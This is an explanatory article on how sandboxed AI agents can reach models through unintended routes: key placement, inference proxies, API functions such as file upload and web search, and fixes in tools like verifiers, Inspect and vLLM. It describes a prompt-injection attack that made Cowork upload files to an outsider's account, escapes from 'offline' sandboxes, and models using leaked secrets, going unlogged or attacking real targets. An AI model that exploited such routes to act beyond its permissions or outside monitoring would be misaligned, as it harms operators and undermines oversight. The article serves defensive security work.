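# Unintended routes from sandboxed development environments to AI models

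## What is an unintended route from a sandbox to a model?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop. The model produces output, software carries out the action the output describes, and the result goes back to the model. A coding agent uses this loop to write and run programs. Because nobody has checked those programs in advance, developers often run them in a sandbox, an environment that limits what code can read, change and contact. The model normally runs outside the sandbox, on its provider's servers. Software reaches it through a model API, the network service that receives requests and returns the model's output.

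Most sandboxed agents keep some connection to a model. An unintended route is a way of using a model, through that connection or a key or tool that comes with it, that the operator did not mean to allow. The operator is whoever sets up the sandbox and is responsible for the model account behind it, for instance a company's engineering team. Most of the public detail about how these systems work comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell them and so have an interest in presenting their designs well. Anthropic has, however, also disclosed several faults that it had to repair.

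### One task, step by step

Codex CLI is an OpenAI agent that works on the user's own computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains it with the example of a developer who asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the text file that introduces a code repository.

The developer's request goes to the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop, calls the model and carries out the tool actions. The harness assembles a prompt containing the request, standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, and a description of the sandbox's limits and the current folder. It then sends the prompt to the model API with a credential (a key, token or machine identity) that proves the caller may use the service. The API's servers run the trained model on the prompt to produce output, a step called inference.

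The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a command to print the README. A model can only propose a shell command, as OpenAI explains in its description of the API that Codex uses, so another program has to run it. The harness passes the command to the sandbox, which runs it and returns the text of the README. The harness then adds that text to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then, and Codex resends the whole conversation with each new request to the model. Heavy traffic to the model API is therefore normal for an agent, which makes extra traffic harder to spot.

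Codex also lets settings on the user's machine determine where it sends requests and which model it uses. It applies its sandbox limits only to its own shell tool. Users can connect other tools through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents), but those tools have to enforce their own limits.

### Where the loop runs and where the key sits

The same task can run with its parts arranged differently, and the arrangement decides what the code in the sandbox finds around it.

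The simplest layout puts everything in the sandbox, including the harness. Anthropic first used this layout for Managed Agents, a hosted service for long-running tasks. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the agent could edit files directly, and engineers didn't have to design interfaces between services. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* calls the layout convenient for prototypes. But the harness needs a key to call the model, so the key is also in the sandbox, alongside the code the model writes. Anthropic says that a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, only had to get the model to read its own environment, and that anyone who obtained the tokens there could start new sessions without restrictions.

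In the second layout, the harness runs outside the sandbox, which only executes code. The harness uses the sandbox as a tool, sending it commands and receiving text back. The key stays with the harness, and every inference call starts outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need to contact the model API. Anthropic rebuilt Managed Agents this way, and Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) that OpenAI had added the same separation to its toolkit for agent developers. Security was only part of the reason. Anthropic found that the median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60 percent, because the harness could call the model before the sandbox had started.

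One drawback of moving the loop outside the sandbox is that a process there may be able to lift the sandbox's limits. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares two of the company's products on this point. Claude Code, a coding agent, has a privileged process outside the sandbox that decides whether the limits apply to each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user clicking "approve" can get that process to run a command without the limits. The first version of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, ran its loop inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and no outside process could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved Cowork's loop out because any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the product unusable. It judged that the move had minimal effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls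 file and network access for the code that the agent runs.

The third layout places an inference proxy between the sandbox and the model API. The proxy forwards requests and may also add the key, check the requests and log them. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for customers who run agents on their own systems, recommends this layout. The harness can stay in the sandbox and send its requests without a key. The proxy adds the key outside the sandbox, so the agent never sees it. But the sandbox still has a working connection to the model, and a proxy that adds the key to every request it receives will do so for any program that can reach it.

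| Layout | Where the harness runs | Where the account key sits | What other code in the sandbox finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop inside | In the sandbox | In the sandbox | A key and a connection |
| Loop outside | On the operator's or provider's machines | With the harness | Neither, unless the operator adds one |
| Proxy | Usually in the sandbox | With the proxy | A connection without a key |

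Real products mix these layouts. Cowork's first version ran its loop inside the virtual machine but kept the user's credentials in the host computer's password store. The virtual machine received only a session token, a credential that is valid for one agent run and has limited permissions. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login. Knowing which credentials are inside each sandbox and what they permit is therefore more useful than knowing the name of the layout.

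### The four mismatches

A route is any working way for code or a person to get inference from a model. The harness's own calls are a route, and the operator wants them. A route becomes unintended when it works for a party, purpose, model or volume that the operator did not mean to allow:

- Party: an outsider obtains the agent's token and starts sessions of their own with it.
- Purpose: a script in the repository uses the connection meant for fixing bugs to generate unrelated text.
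- Model: a team sets up its agent with a small, cheap model, but the key also works for the provider's most capable one.
- Volume: a program in the sandbox sends a hundred thousand requests over a connection that the operator provided for a single task.

A route can be unintended in more than one way. An outsider with an uncapped key, for example, is not an intended user and very likely uses the model more than intended.

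The definition depends on what the operator intended, so it can be hard to apply when the operator never decided how much use was too much. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) accept the same difficulty by counting a use as unauthorized when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. They also warn that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. The definition also doesn't require an attacker. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) assumes well-meaning but fallible agents running on infrastructure that works as designed, and still finds that they exceed what their operators intended.

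A borderline case comes from Cowork, whose virtual machine could contact only the network destinations on an allowlist. The list had to include Anthropic's own API for the agent to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead the agent to upload other files through that API to a stranger's Anthropic account. The proxy let these uploads through because it checked only their destination. Anthropic fixed this with a stricter proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. The case is borderline because the connection carried file storage rather than inference, but it still served a purpose other than the one it was permitted for. Anthropic concluded that putting a destination on an allowlist grants access to every function it offers, including those the operator never considered.

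An unintended route also differs from the theft of model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a person who copies them can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like. An unintended route gives its user only the model's output. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and each request still passes through the provider's safeguards, which are classifiers, refusals, usage limits and logging. The operator or the provider can also cut the route off once they know about it, for example by revoking a key. Doing so limits the harm but does not undo whatever the user has already obtained.

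### Three kinds of route

A request to a commercial model API normally needs a network path and a credential. Routes differ in which of these the operator has unintentionally left available.

An open network connection is enough to reach a model when a later component, such as an inference proxy, adds the credentials to the request. Code that can connect to the proxy can then use the model without holding a key.

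A usable credential works from anywhere that can reach the API. Someone can copy a key out of the sandbox and use it from their own computer, even after the sandbox no longer exists. Revoking the key will then stop them, but tightening the sandbox's allowlist will not.

A tool can also call the model on someone else's behalf. For example, a code-review service might run outside the sandbox, hold its own key and send whatever text it receives to a model. The caller needs only permission to use the tool, not a key or a connection to the API. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends building tools for other services in roughly this way, because the authenticated request then happens outside the sandbox and the agent never sees the credential. This is a good way to protect keys, but it also lets everyone who can call the tool use its permissions, within whatever limits the tool enforces.

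Privilege escalation, which means gaining permissions beyond those granted, either a higher level or another user's, can play a part in all three. A program that becomes administrator of a machine may be able to loosen the network rules, read a key from another user's files, or call a tool that the operator reserved for someone else. Anthropic's guide therefore suggests running the agent as an ordinary user, removing special system permissions and preventing processes from acquiring new ones. Goel points out that escalation sometimes requires no software flaw. An agent in a tightly limited sandbox may have permission to start an automated build pipeline whose jobs run with production credentials that the agent could not read directly.

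Whether privilege escalation leads to model access depends on what the program can then find, such as credentials. In Cowork's first design, the user's own credentials never entered the virtual machine, so a program that became administrator there would not have found them.

### Least privilege, the confused deputy and ambient authority

All of this has a history that is much older than language models, and three ideas from it recur whenever engineers discuss agents.

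Least privilege means giving each program or person "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder put it. Their two main reasons are that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody suspects misuse. They also explain that excess permissions tend to persist because people don't try improper paths in ordinary use, so they don't notice a mistake that opens one. An agent's model key is a good example, since a key that permits too much works just as smoothly as one that permits the right amount. Anthropic questions relying on narrow permissions alone, because limiting a token involves guessing what a model cannot do with it, and models keep improving. It therefore kept tokens out of the sandbox altogether, which is arguably the fullest application of least privilege, since the code there did not need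 them.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, with no way to state which one it was using. He proposed "capabilities", references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it, so that users could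 give the compiler only files they were entitled to write. A tool with its own model key is in much the same position as that compiler, because the caller supplies the text that determines how the tool uses its key.

Ambient authority means the permissions a program has because of where it runs, rather than because someone granted them for the task. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for the right person. Unix file permissions work this way, since a program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request. In a sandbox, ambient authority can come from an API key stored in the environment's settings, or from a cloud machine whose identity the model service accepts. Every program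 that runs there can use that authority, including a software package the agent has just installed.

Goel tested this on a small scale with an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and had five tools. In ten runs with secrets left in the environment and no protections, the agent behaved unsafely every time. Simple measures substantially reduced unsafe behaviour across the experiment's scenarios; in this one, the measure was clearing the secrets from the environment beforehand. Ten runs of one model in a scenario built to expose the problem are not enough to estimate how often it happens in real deployments, but they suggest that an agent needs little ingenuity to use a permission available in its environment.

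## How much harm can unintended model access do?

The harm depends mostly on which model the route reaches and what safeguards the developer has placed around it. A stranger who uses a public model through someone else's key runs up a bill for the key's owner. If the key also reaches a model that the developer hasn't released, or one without its usual safeguards, the stranger gets access they couldn't have bought. Agents that run without logging are a further concern, because the unintended user may then be a model.

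Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), in which the company assesses catastrophic risks from its models and discloses several of its own failures. Nobody outside the company has audited the report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review but had not done so when the report came out.

### Cost, and the trade in stolen access

Model providers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and they bill the credential's owner no matter who sent the requests. The total depends on the model's price, the rate of requests and the time before someone notices. For example, unwanted traffic at 200 dollars an hour costs 9,600 dollars over a weekend and 67,200 dollars over two weeks. A faulty program in a sandbox can run up these charges as easily as a thief can. A spending cap limits the loss, but the owner's legitimate programs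 may stop working when the account reaches the cap.

In 2024 the security company Sysdig described an attack it called LLMjacking, in which intruders used stolen cloud credentials to run hosted language models at the account holder's expense, apparently to sell the access to others. The seller doesn't pay for the inference, and so keeps whatever the buyer pays as profit. The buyer gets a discount and can send requests under somebody else's name, which is useful to people the provider has banned or would turn away.

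The owner of a stolen key can lose more than money. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data, employees or customers. The company caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time.

Anthropic also uses the demand for free inference in an argument about safety. It considered whether an attacker could use prompt injection to hijack an agent that has broad internet access and is exempt from the usual classifiers, and then put it to work on biological weapons. It rated meaningful help by this route as extremely unlikely, partly because a dependable way of hijacking such agents would already be worth money for ordinary work, and no significant operation of that kind seems to have succeeded. This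 is weak evidence, because a thief who can steal or buy a key has less reason to hijack agents, and one who had found a good method would try to keep it secret.

### The contractors' key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic received an outside tip about its data-labelling vendors, firms whose contractors write and rate examples used to train models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic then confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The flaw was in a data collection platform, according to *Reading It For The Cybers*.

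One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was keeping from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The path stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available through it for about two of them, which is why accounts of the case give both lengths. The provider's safeguards normally still apply to an unintended route, but during this time the model ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

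Anthropic learned of the access from an outsider's tip, after the path had been open for weeks. It contained the access within 90 minutes of the tip and closed the path the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data or break into the company's core networks.

The vendors had hired the contractors to work with Anthropic's models, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's warning that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. The contractors' key also gave them more access than their work required. If it had reached only the models in their assignments, the same flaw would have done much less damage.

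Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons. His main worry is distillation, or training another model on the first one's output. That may give the second model some of the first one's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they produce a real improvement on tests of high-risk skills. A simple script could collect 10,000 transcripts in two weeks, at about 30 an hour, so the distillation risk depends more on how many conversations the contractors had than on how many days they had access.

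SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a similar case that April, citing an unnamed source who spoke to Bloomberg. Members of an online forum had reportedly been using Mythos Preview regularly, though not for cybersecurity. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a vendor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and located the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor. The two stories may describe the same event, but The Next Web does not connect them, and the forum's members reportedly began with credentials that one of them already held, whereas the contractors exploited a flaw to get a key.

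Access to an unreleased model can be worse in one respect, because its developer may not have finished testing it. Anthropic's internal Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2 and has not run the full set of pre-release tests on it. If an outsider gained access, Anthropic would know less about the model than it usually knows about a released one.

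### Eleven months without classifiers

The key gave a few people access for a few weeks. A second failure on the same platforms affected around 50,000 people for eleven months, and none of them had to exploit anything.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where vendors' workers converse with models and rate their answers. The requests carried a flag, a setting that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have caught, so no alerts reached reviewers. The workers generated about 133 million exchanges in this period, and the great majority of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and Anthropic concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have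 been hired by a vendor.

Anthropic afterwards had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that a person had sent in the stored conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which people were trying to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

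That is only partly reassuring, because staff read 92 transcripts chosen from a set that Sonnet 5 had selected, so the result depends heavily on how much the model missed. Anthropic adds that most of the conversations were short, and that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. Mowshowitz doubts the second claim. He argues that a group might be stuck on only one or two obstacles, in which case a single conversation could make a substantial difference.

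Finding this gap also led Anthropic to see an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The classifiers were still off when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) put the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic had not considered the human feedback platforms in that assessment, and has since revised that rating up to low.

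The two failures need different remedies. Anthropic never meant the contractors to have their key, so it could end that problem by cutting off their access. The vendors' workers were supposed to use its models, and only the classifiers were missing from their connection. A thorough audit of credentials would not have found this, because the connection was permitted. Finding it required checking that the classifiers were running.

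A July 2026 test suggests what a capable model may do without safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran one exercise 122 times with several models that had internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted on its own initiative against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5, with its normal safeguards removed, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its August report. Because the institute allowed the internet access deliberately, the test doesn't measure how often unintended routes lead to such behaviour. But it does mean that someone who finds one of these routes could set off an attack they never asked for.

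### Agents that nobody logs

Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model, roughly one that acts in ways its developer would find clearly objectionable, could contribute to a catastrophe. One is a "persistent rogue internal deployment", a term that already appears in Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains it as a misaligned model hiding, undetected, inside Anthropic's own systems. The weights can stay where they are, and the model keeps running on the company's machines but outside the company's control and monitoring. A model that copies its weights to outside computers and runs there falls under a separate pathway, self-exfiltration.

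In this case, the user of the unintended route is a model. An agent pursuing a project of its own would still need a harness to keep calling the model and a service to answer those calls. Someone may notice the calls if they go through the normal logs, but if the agent uses a forgotten key or an unmonitored internal service, it can continue for as long as the connection works.

Anthropic's safety argument depends on the logs. The LessWrong post sets out the argument for harms that Anthropic could still reverse: a misaligned model would probably have to try many times, many of those attempts would happen where monitors can see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then step in. Anthropic also argues that it would probably detect and stop harder-to-reverse harms in time, including a rogue internal deployment.

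Even a monitor that samples little traffic is more likely to catch an agent that makes many harmful requests. Anthropic samples 0.2 percent of one category of its internal traffic. If the sampling is random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of *n* harmful requests is 1 − 0.998*ⁿ*, which is about 18 percent for 100 requests and 86 percent for 1,000. The real chance of detection is lower, because the monitor also has to flag the request as harmful. If the traffic isn't monitored, the chance stays at zero however many requests the agent makes, and people have to find out some other way. Anthropic noticed one group of unlogged sub-agents only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

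In August Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low but not negligible" in February. The rating covers all eight pathways together. The company thinks its arguments probably still support "very low", and says it chose the higher rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

Mowshowitz finds the reasoning too weak for that confidence and is inclined to call the risk medium. He objects that Anthropic's claim that it would detect rogue deployments rests on another claim he rejects, that its list of threats is sufficient. He accepts that a deployment large enough to meet Anthropic's definition would probably be noticed. But the definition is demanding, and a smaller or shorter deployment might fall outside it and still do harm. He also cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access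 141,006 times. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review, which it began after events at OpenAI.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that much of Anthropic's case rests on a more basic assumption, that current models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight in secret. This allows the company to treat a lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it. The assumption may well be correct for today's models, but the inference works only for traffic that somebody records and examines, so each unlogged route to a model weakens it a little.

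### A billing problem or a safety problem?

The known cases give considerable support to the view that unintended access is mostly a billing problem. The forum group reportedly avoided cybersecurity work, and Anthropic's reviews of the contractors' logs and the vendor traffic found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026), which describes cyber operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, found no malicious activity on its Mythos or Fable models. Most people who want free inference probably want it for the same ordinary purposes as paying customers.

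The same cases also show the limits of that view. The operations in the threat report all used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so a stolen key doesn't have to reach a restricted model to be useful to an attacker. Every finding of no misuse also depends on someone having kept records and searched them well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* is concerned with what a very capable model will do when someone gives it a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect constraints. It warns that unauthorized users could cause a loss of control without intending to. The AI Security Institute's test makes this warning harder to dismiss, although the institute had removed the safeguards itself.

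The harm depends first on which model the route reaches and whether its safeguards were running. A leaked key for a widely available model, with classifiers on and a spending cap, is almost entirely a billing problem because anyone could have bought the same service, though the thief is also hiding behind the owner's name. A key for a restricted model, or any route that bypasses the classifiers, is a safety problem even if the bill is small.

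The next factor is how complete the logs are. Complete logs can show that an alarming incident did little harm, and Anthropic could reassure people about the contractors only because it had them. Without logs, a small bill shows only that the user didn't send many requests, which rules out large-scale distillation but not one dangerous conversation. It also matters whether a person or an agent was using the route, and whether the access has ended. A person whose key is revoked has to find another one, but an agent that is still running may have other credentials within reach, so the operator has to stop the agent as well as revoke the key.

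## Why can a sandbox without internet access still reach a model?

Developers usually call a sandbox "offline" when the programs in it can't open web pages or download software. Many offline sandboxes still have one connection, to the model API. A harness that runs inside the sandbox needs this connection to get the model's next output.

A sandbox without internet access can still reach a model both in the usual proxy layout and when the whole loop runs in the sandbox. An operator can disconnect the sandbox completely only by running the harness outside it.

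Evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, often keep the harness inside the sandbox. Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape* explains that evaluators block the web so that the model can't look up published solutions, but the agent still has to reach the model's API. In verifiers, the company's toolkit for training and testing agents, the harness never contacts the model's provider directly, according to Prime Intellect's *Architecture*. It sends each request to an "interception server", a type of inference proxy, which forwards the request in the API format the harness expects and records the exchange. The sandbox is offline in the sense that its own programs can't fetch web pages, but the provider's servers are on the internet and can fetch them.

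Even when the harness runs outside the sandbox, an agent may not be fully offline. Some harnesses, including Codex, can offer the model a web search. The results enter the conversation through the harness, and the model can copy what it has read into a file in the sandbox. The sandbox's network rules don't block this because the sandbox never makes the connection.

### What a model API offers besides text

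Commercial model APIs do much more than accept text and return text. Depending on the provider, they may offer:

- File storage: a program uploads a file to an account and refers to it in later requests.
- Web search: the provider's servers search the web and give the results to the model.
- Code execution: the provider runs the model's code on its own machines.
- Remote tools: the provider's servers connect to an MCP server elsewhere on the internet.
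- Remote files: a request gives the web address of an image or document, and a server downloads it.
- Stored conversations: a request continues from an earlier response that the provider has kept.
- A choice of models: each request names the model that should answer it.

Several of these move work from the sandbox to a machine that the sandbox's limits don't cover. For example, Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run a model's code in its own sandbox or through the model provider's code execution service. According to UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, the provider's service runs on the provider's infrastructure. Restrictions on the Inspect sandbox therefore don't apply to code run there.

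A network allowlist can't separate these functions, because it normally works by destination. The connection to the API is encrypted, so a filter that doesn't decrypt it can read the domain name and measure the amount of traffic, but can't read the request. A file upload and a request for text go to the same domain, so the filter has to allow both or neither.

Once a proxy decrypts the traffic, it can block file storage, which usually has its own address on the API server. But web search, remote files and the choice of model are settings within an ordinary request for text, so the proxy has to read the whole request and understand its format to control them. The API key doesn't necessarily limit what a request can use either, since one key often works for everything the account can use.

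Organisations that run their own models have a similar problem. vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, also has functions for transcribing audio, comparing texts, pausing the server and updating the model's weights. Its optional key check protects only some of its functions. vLLM's *Security* lists others that need no key, including one that gives the same inference as the protected functions. A program that can connect to the server may therefore be able to use the model without a key, even though the operator has set one. The recommended fix is a reverse proxy, which sits in front of the server and forwards only requests for functions the operator has chosen.

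### The Cowork file uploads

The Claude Cowork case mentioned earlier shows how an unexamined API function can defeat an otherwise working sandbox. Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which showed that a stranger could obtain files from a user's folder. The weakness existed before Cowork was released. PromptArmor credits Johann Rehberger with finding it in Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, and says Anthropic had acknowledged his report without fixing the problem.

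Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that Cowork's allowlist was meant to protect users from prompt injections that try to send their data elsewhere. The list still had to include Anthropic's own API.

In the demonstration, the malicious document contained hidden instructions and an outsider's API key. The agent used that key to upload the user's files to the outsider's account, where the outsider could read them and ask Claude questions about them. Cowork did not ask the user to approve any of this.

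Most of the security measures worked. The virtual machine kept the agent away from the rest of the computer, and the network proxy confirmed that the destination was on the list. The key was also genuine, so there was no obvious reason for the file service to refuse it. But nothing checked whether the key belonged to this user's session. Unlike in the stolen-key cases, the outsider supplied a key instead of taking one.

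A more resistant model would have helped, but probably not enough. PromptArmor first used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and then got the same result with the stronger Opus 4.5 in a different scenario. Two successful demonstrations don't show how often such an attack would work. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against a later model, Opus 4.7, in about 0.1 percent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 percent of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. These are good results, but they also suggest why Anthropic wanted a fixed limit outside the model.

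Two days after PromptArmor's article, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. The eventual fix was the stricter proxy, which runs inside the virtual machine and decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API. It rejects every key other than the machine's own session token, even valid ones, and blocks the request headers that would let Anthropic's servers fetch material from other addresses.

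Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its API servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other customer's software. The virtual machine is the last place where a program can identify a request as coming from this session, and therefore as one that should carry this session's token. But the check depends on the separation between the proxy and the agent's code, and a program that became administrator of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the check.

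The token does not restrict what the agent may do with the API. The agent could still upload a file using the session's own token, but the file should then stay in the user's account, which is enough to stop this particular attack because the outsider can't collect it there.

### An allowlist entry as a grant of capability

Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. An administrator deciding whether to add a domain would ask who owns it and whether they are trustworthy. Anthropic's API passes that test easily, since the user already trusts Anthropic with the conversation. Anthropic now prefers to think of an entry as a "capability grant", so the administrator has to ask what a hostile program could do with each function available at that domain, including with its own account.

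The same question applies to other common entries. In a review of Cowork, the security company Pluto Security found that business customers' allowlists included GitHub and services that distribute software packages. Developers need these to download code, but GitHub also accepts uploads from anyone with an account, so an entry that appears to allow only downloads may also allow uploads.

Anthropic also learned from the case to be wary of security software written in-house. The virtual machine and other established components held, but the proxy Anthropic had built itself failed. The compromise of a package proxy in July 2026 is another reason to be wary of proxies in general.

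The new proxy also covers only traffic from the virtual machine. Pluto Security points out that Cowork's web search does not pass through the product's network controls. This is consistent with an Anthropic support page, which says the web tools keep working when the virtual machine is unavailable. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), Anthropic began running Cowork's sandbox on its own servers by default in July 2026. Anthropic says that sessions there can't reach private or internal addresses. That protects the customer's internal network, but an administrator who wants to keep the agent off the web still has to restrict the search tool separately.

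### Extending the sandbox's limits to the provider

In August 2026, Prime Intellect reported that a publicly available model had reached the web from an "offline" sandbox in one test run by using legitimate functions of the model API. Before publishing, the company informed several evaluation organisations, including UK AISI and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. The resulting fixes apply the sandbox's network policy to everything other machines do on the sandbox's behalf.

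In version 0.3.1 of verifiers, an operator lists the domains an agent may or may not contact, and verifiers applies the same lists to the sandbox and the interception server. If the agent requests the provider's web search, the interception server adds the list of allowed domains to the request, and the operator relies on the provider to restrict the search accordingly. If a request contains the address of a remote file, verifiers checks the domain itself and removes any address on the denylist before forwarding the request. The interception server can also rewrite search results before they reach the agent, so the operator can remove any remaining material the agent should not see.

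Inspect's developers chose stricter defaults. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that since version 0.3.255, released on 9 August, sandboxed agents can't use a provider's web search, code execution or remote tools unless the evaluation grants them. They also can't make Inspect fetch a web address or read a file on the host computer by including it as an image or document. Meridian Labs, which works on Inspect, made similar changes to Inspect SWE, an extension for running coding agents.

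On 21 August Inspect began rejecting any file that a sandboxed agent does not include in the request itself. This is simpler and safer than deciding which addresses are acceptable, but someone has to download any permitted file beforehand. Since 6 October, settings such as the domains that a web search may cover have come only from the evaluation. Previously, the agent's request could override them. Code in the sandbox can write that request, so any restriction in it is only as reliable as that code.

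Remote files create a different risk when an organisation runs its own model server. The server is often on an internal network and can reach systems that the sandbox can't. If it downloads files from any address in a request, a program in the sandbox may be able to use it to contact those systems. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. The model server vLLM had such a flaw, which the vulnerability database CIRCL (2025) lists as high severity. It affected versions from 0.5.0 until 0.11.0, which added an allowlist of domains from which vLLM may download media.

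After its August finding, Prime Intellect examined other model servers and reported the weaknesses it found. The main changes differ in whether they protect an operator who does nothing:

| Software | Version | Change | Protects without further setup? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| verifiers | 0.3.1 | Applies the sandbox's domain lists to web search and remote files | No, the operator must set the lists |
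| Inspect | 0.3.255 | Blocks provider-run web search, code execution and remote tools unless the evaluation grants them | Yes |
| Inspect | 0.3.260 | Rejects files that are not in the request itself | Yes |
| vLLM | 0.11.0 | Offers an allowlist for media downloads | No |
| SGLang | 0.5.18 | Offers an allowlist for media downloads | No |
| TensorRT LLM | 1.3.0rc15 | Turns off remote downloads | Yes |
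| Dynamo | 1.4.0 | Turns off remote downloads | Yes |

SGLang is another open-source model server, and TensorRT LLM and Dynamo are NVIDIA's software for running models. Turning downloads off by default is better for most agent sandboxes, because people often don't change optional settings. An optional allowlist suits a public service whose customers expect to submit web addresses. Prime Intellect recommends these protections for internal training servers as well, where operators may assume that every request comes from a trusted program.

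Attackers can also get around an allowlist. An approved website can redirect a download to an address that isn't approved, so vLLM's developers suggest turning redirects off. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a later fault in vLLM's address check. The server interpreted an address to check it against the list, then passed the original text to a separate download routine, which could interpret it differently. An attacker could use this to contact an internal management service and destabilise the system. The usual fix for this type of fault is to download from exactly the address that the check approved.

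### One request through a strict proxy

A strict inference proxy combines these measures. Suppose a company uses an agent to fix how its booking site displays dates. The agent has read the code and a customer's screenshot, and the harness now sends the model a request for the next step, which is exactly what the operator meant to allow. The request contains 200 kilobytes of conversation, the screenshot, a description of one tool for running commands in the sandbox, the name of a mid-priced model and a session token.

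The proxy first checks that the caller's token belongs to this run and hasn't expired. It refuses any request that has no token or uses somebody else's key. Without this check, any program that can connect to the proxy gets free inference, and an outsider can supply a key, as in the Cowork case. Even specialised tools lacked this check until recently. Verifiers began requiring authentication at its interception server in May 2026, according to Prime Intellect's *Verifiers v0.1.15.dev0 Release Notes* (2026). Once the token passes, the proxy replaces it with the real account key.

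Next, the proxy compares the model's name with the one chosen for the task, because the account key may also work for models that cost far more or that the company reserves for a few employees. Since October, Inspect has handled requests for an unknown model by using the evaluation's own model and logging a warning. This lets harnesses that request another model for a minor job keep working, but refusing the request would make a configuration mistake easier to notice.

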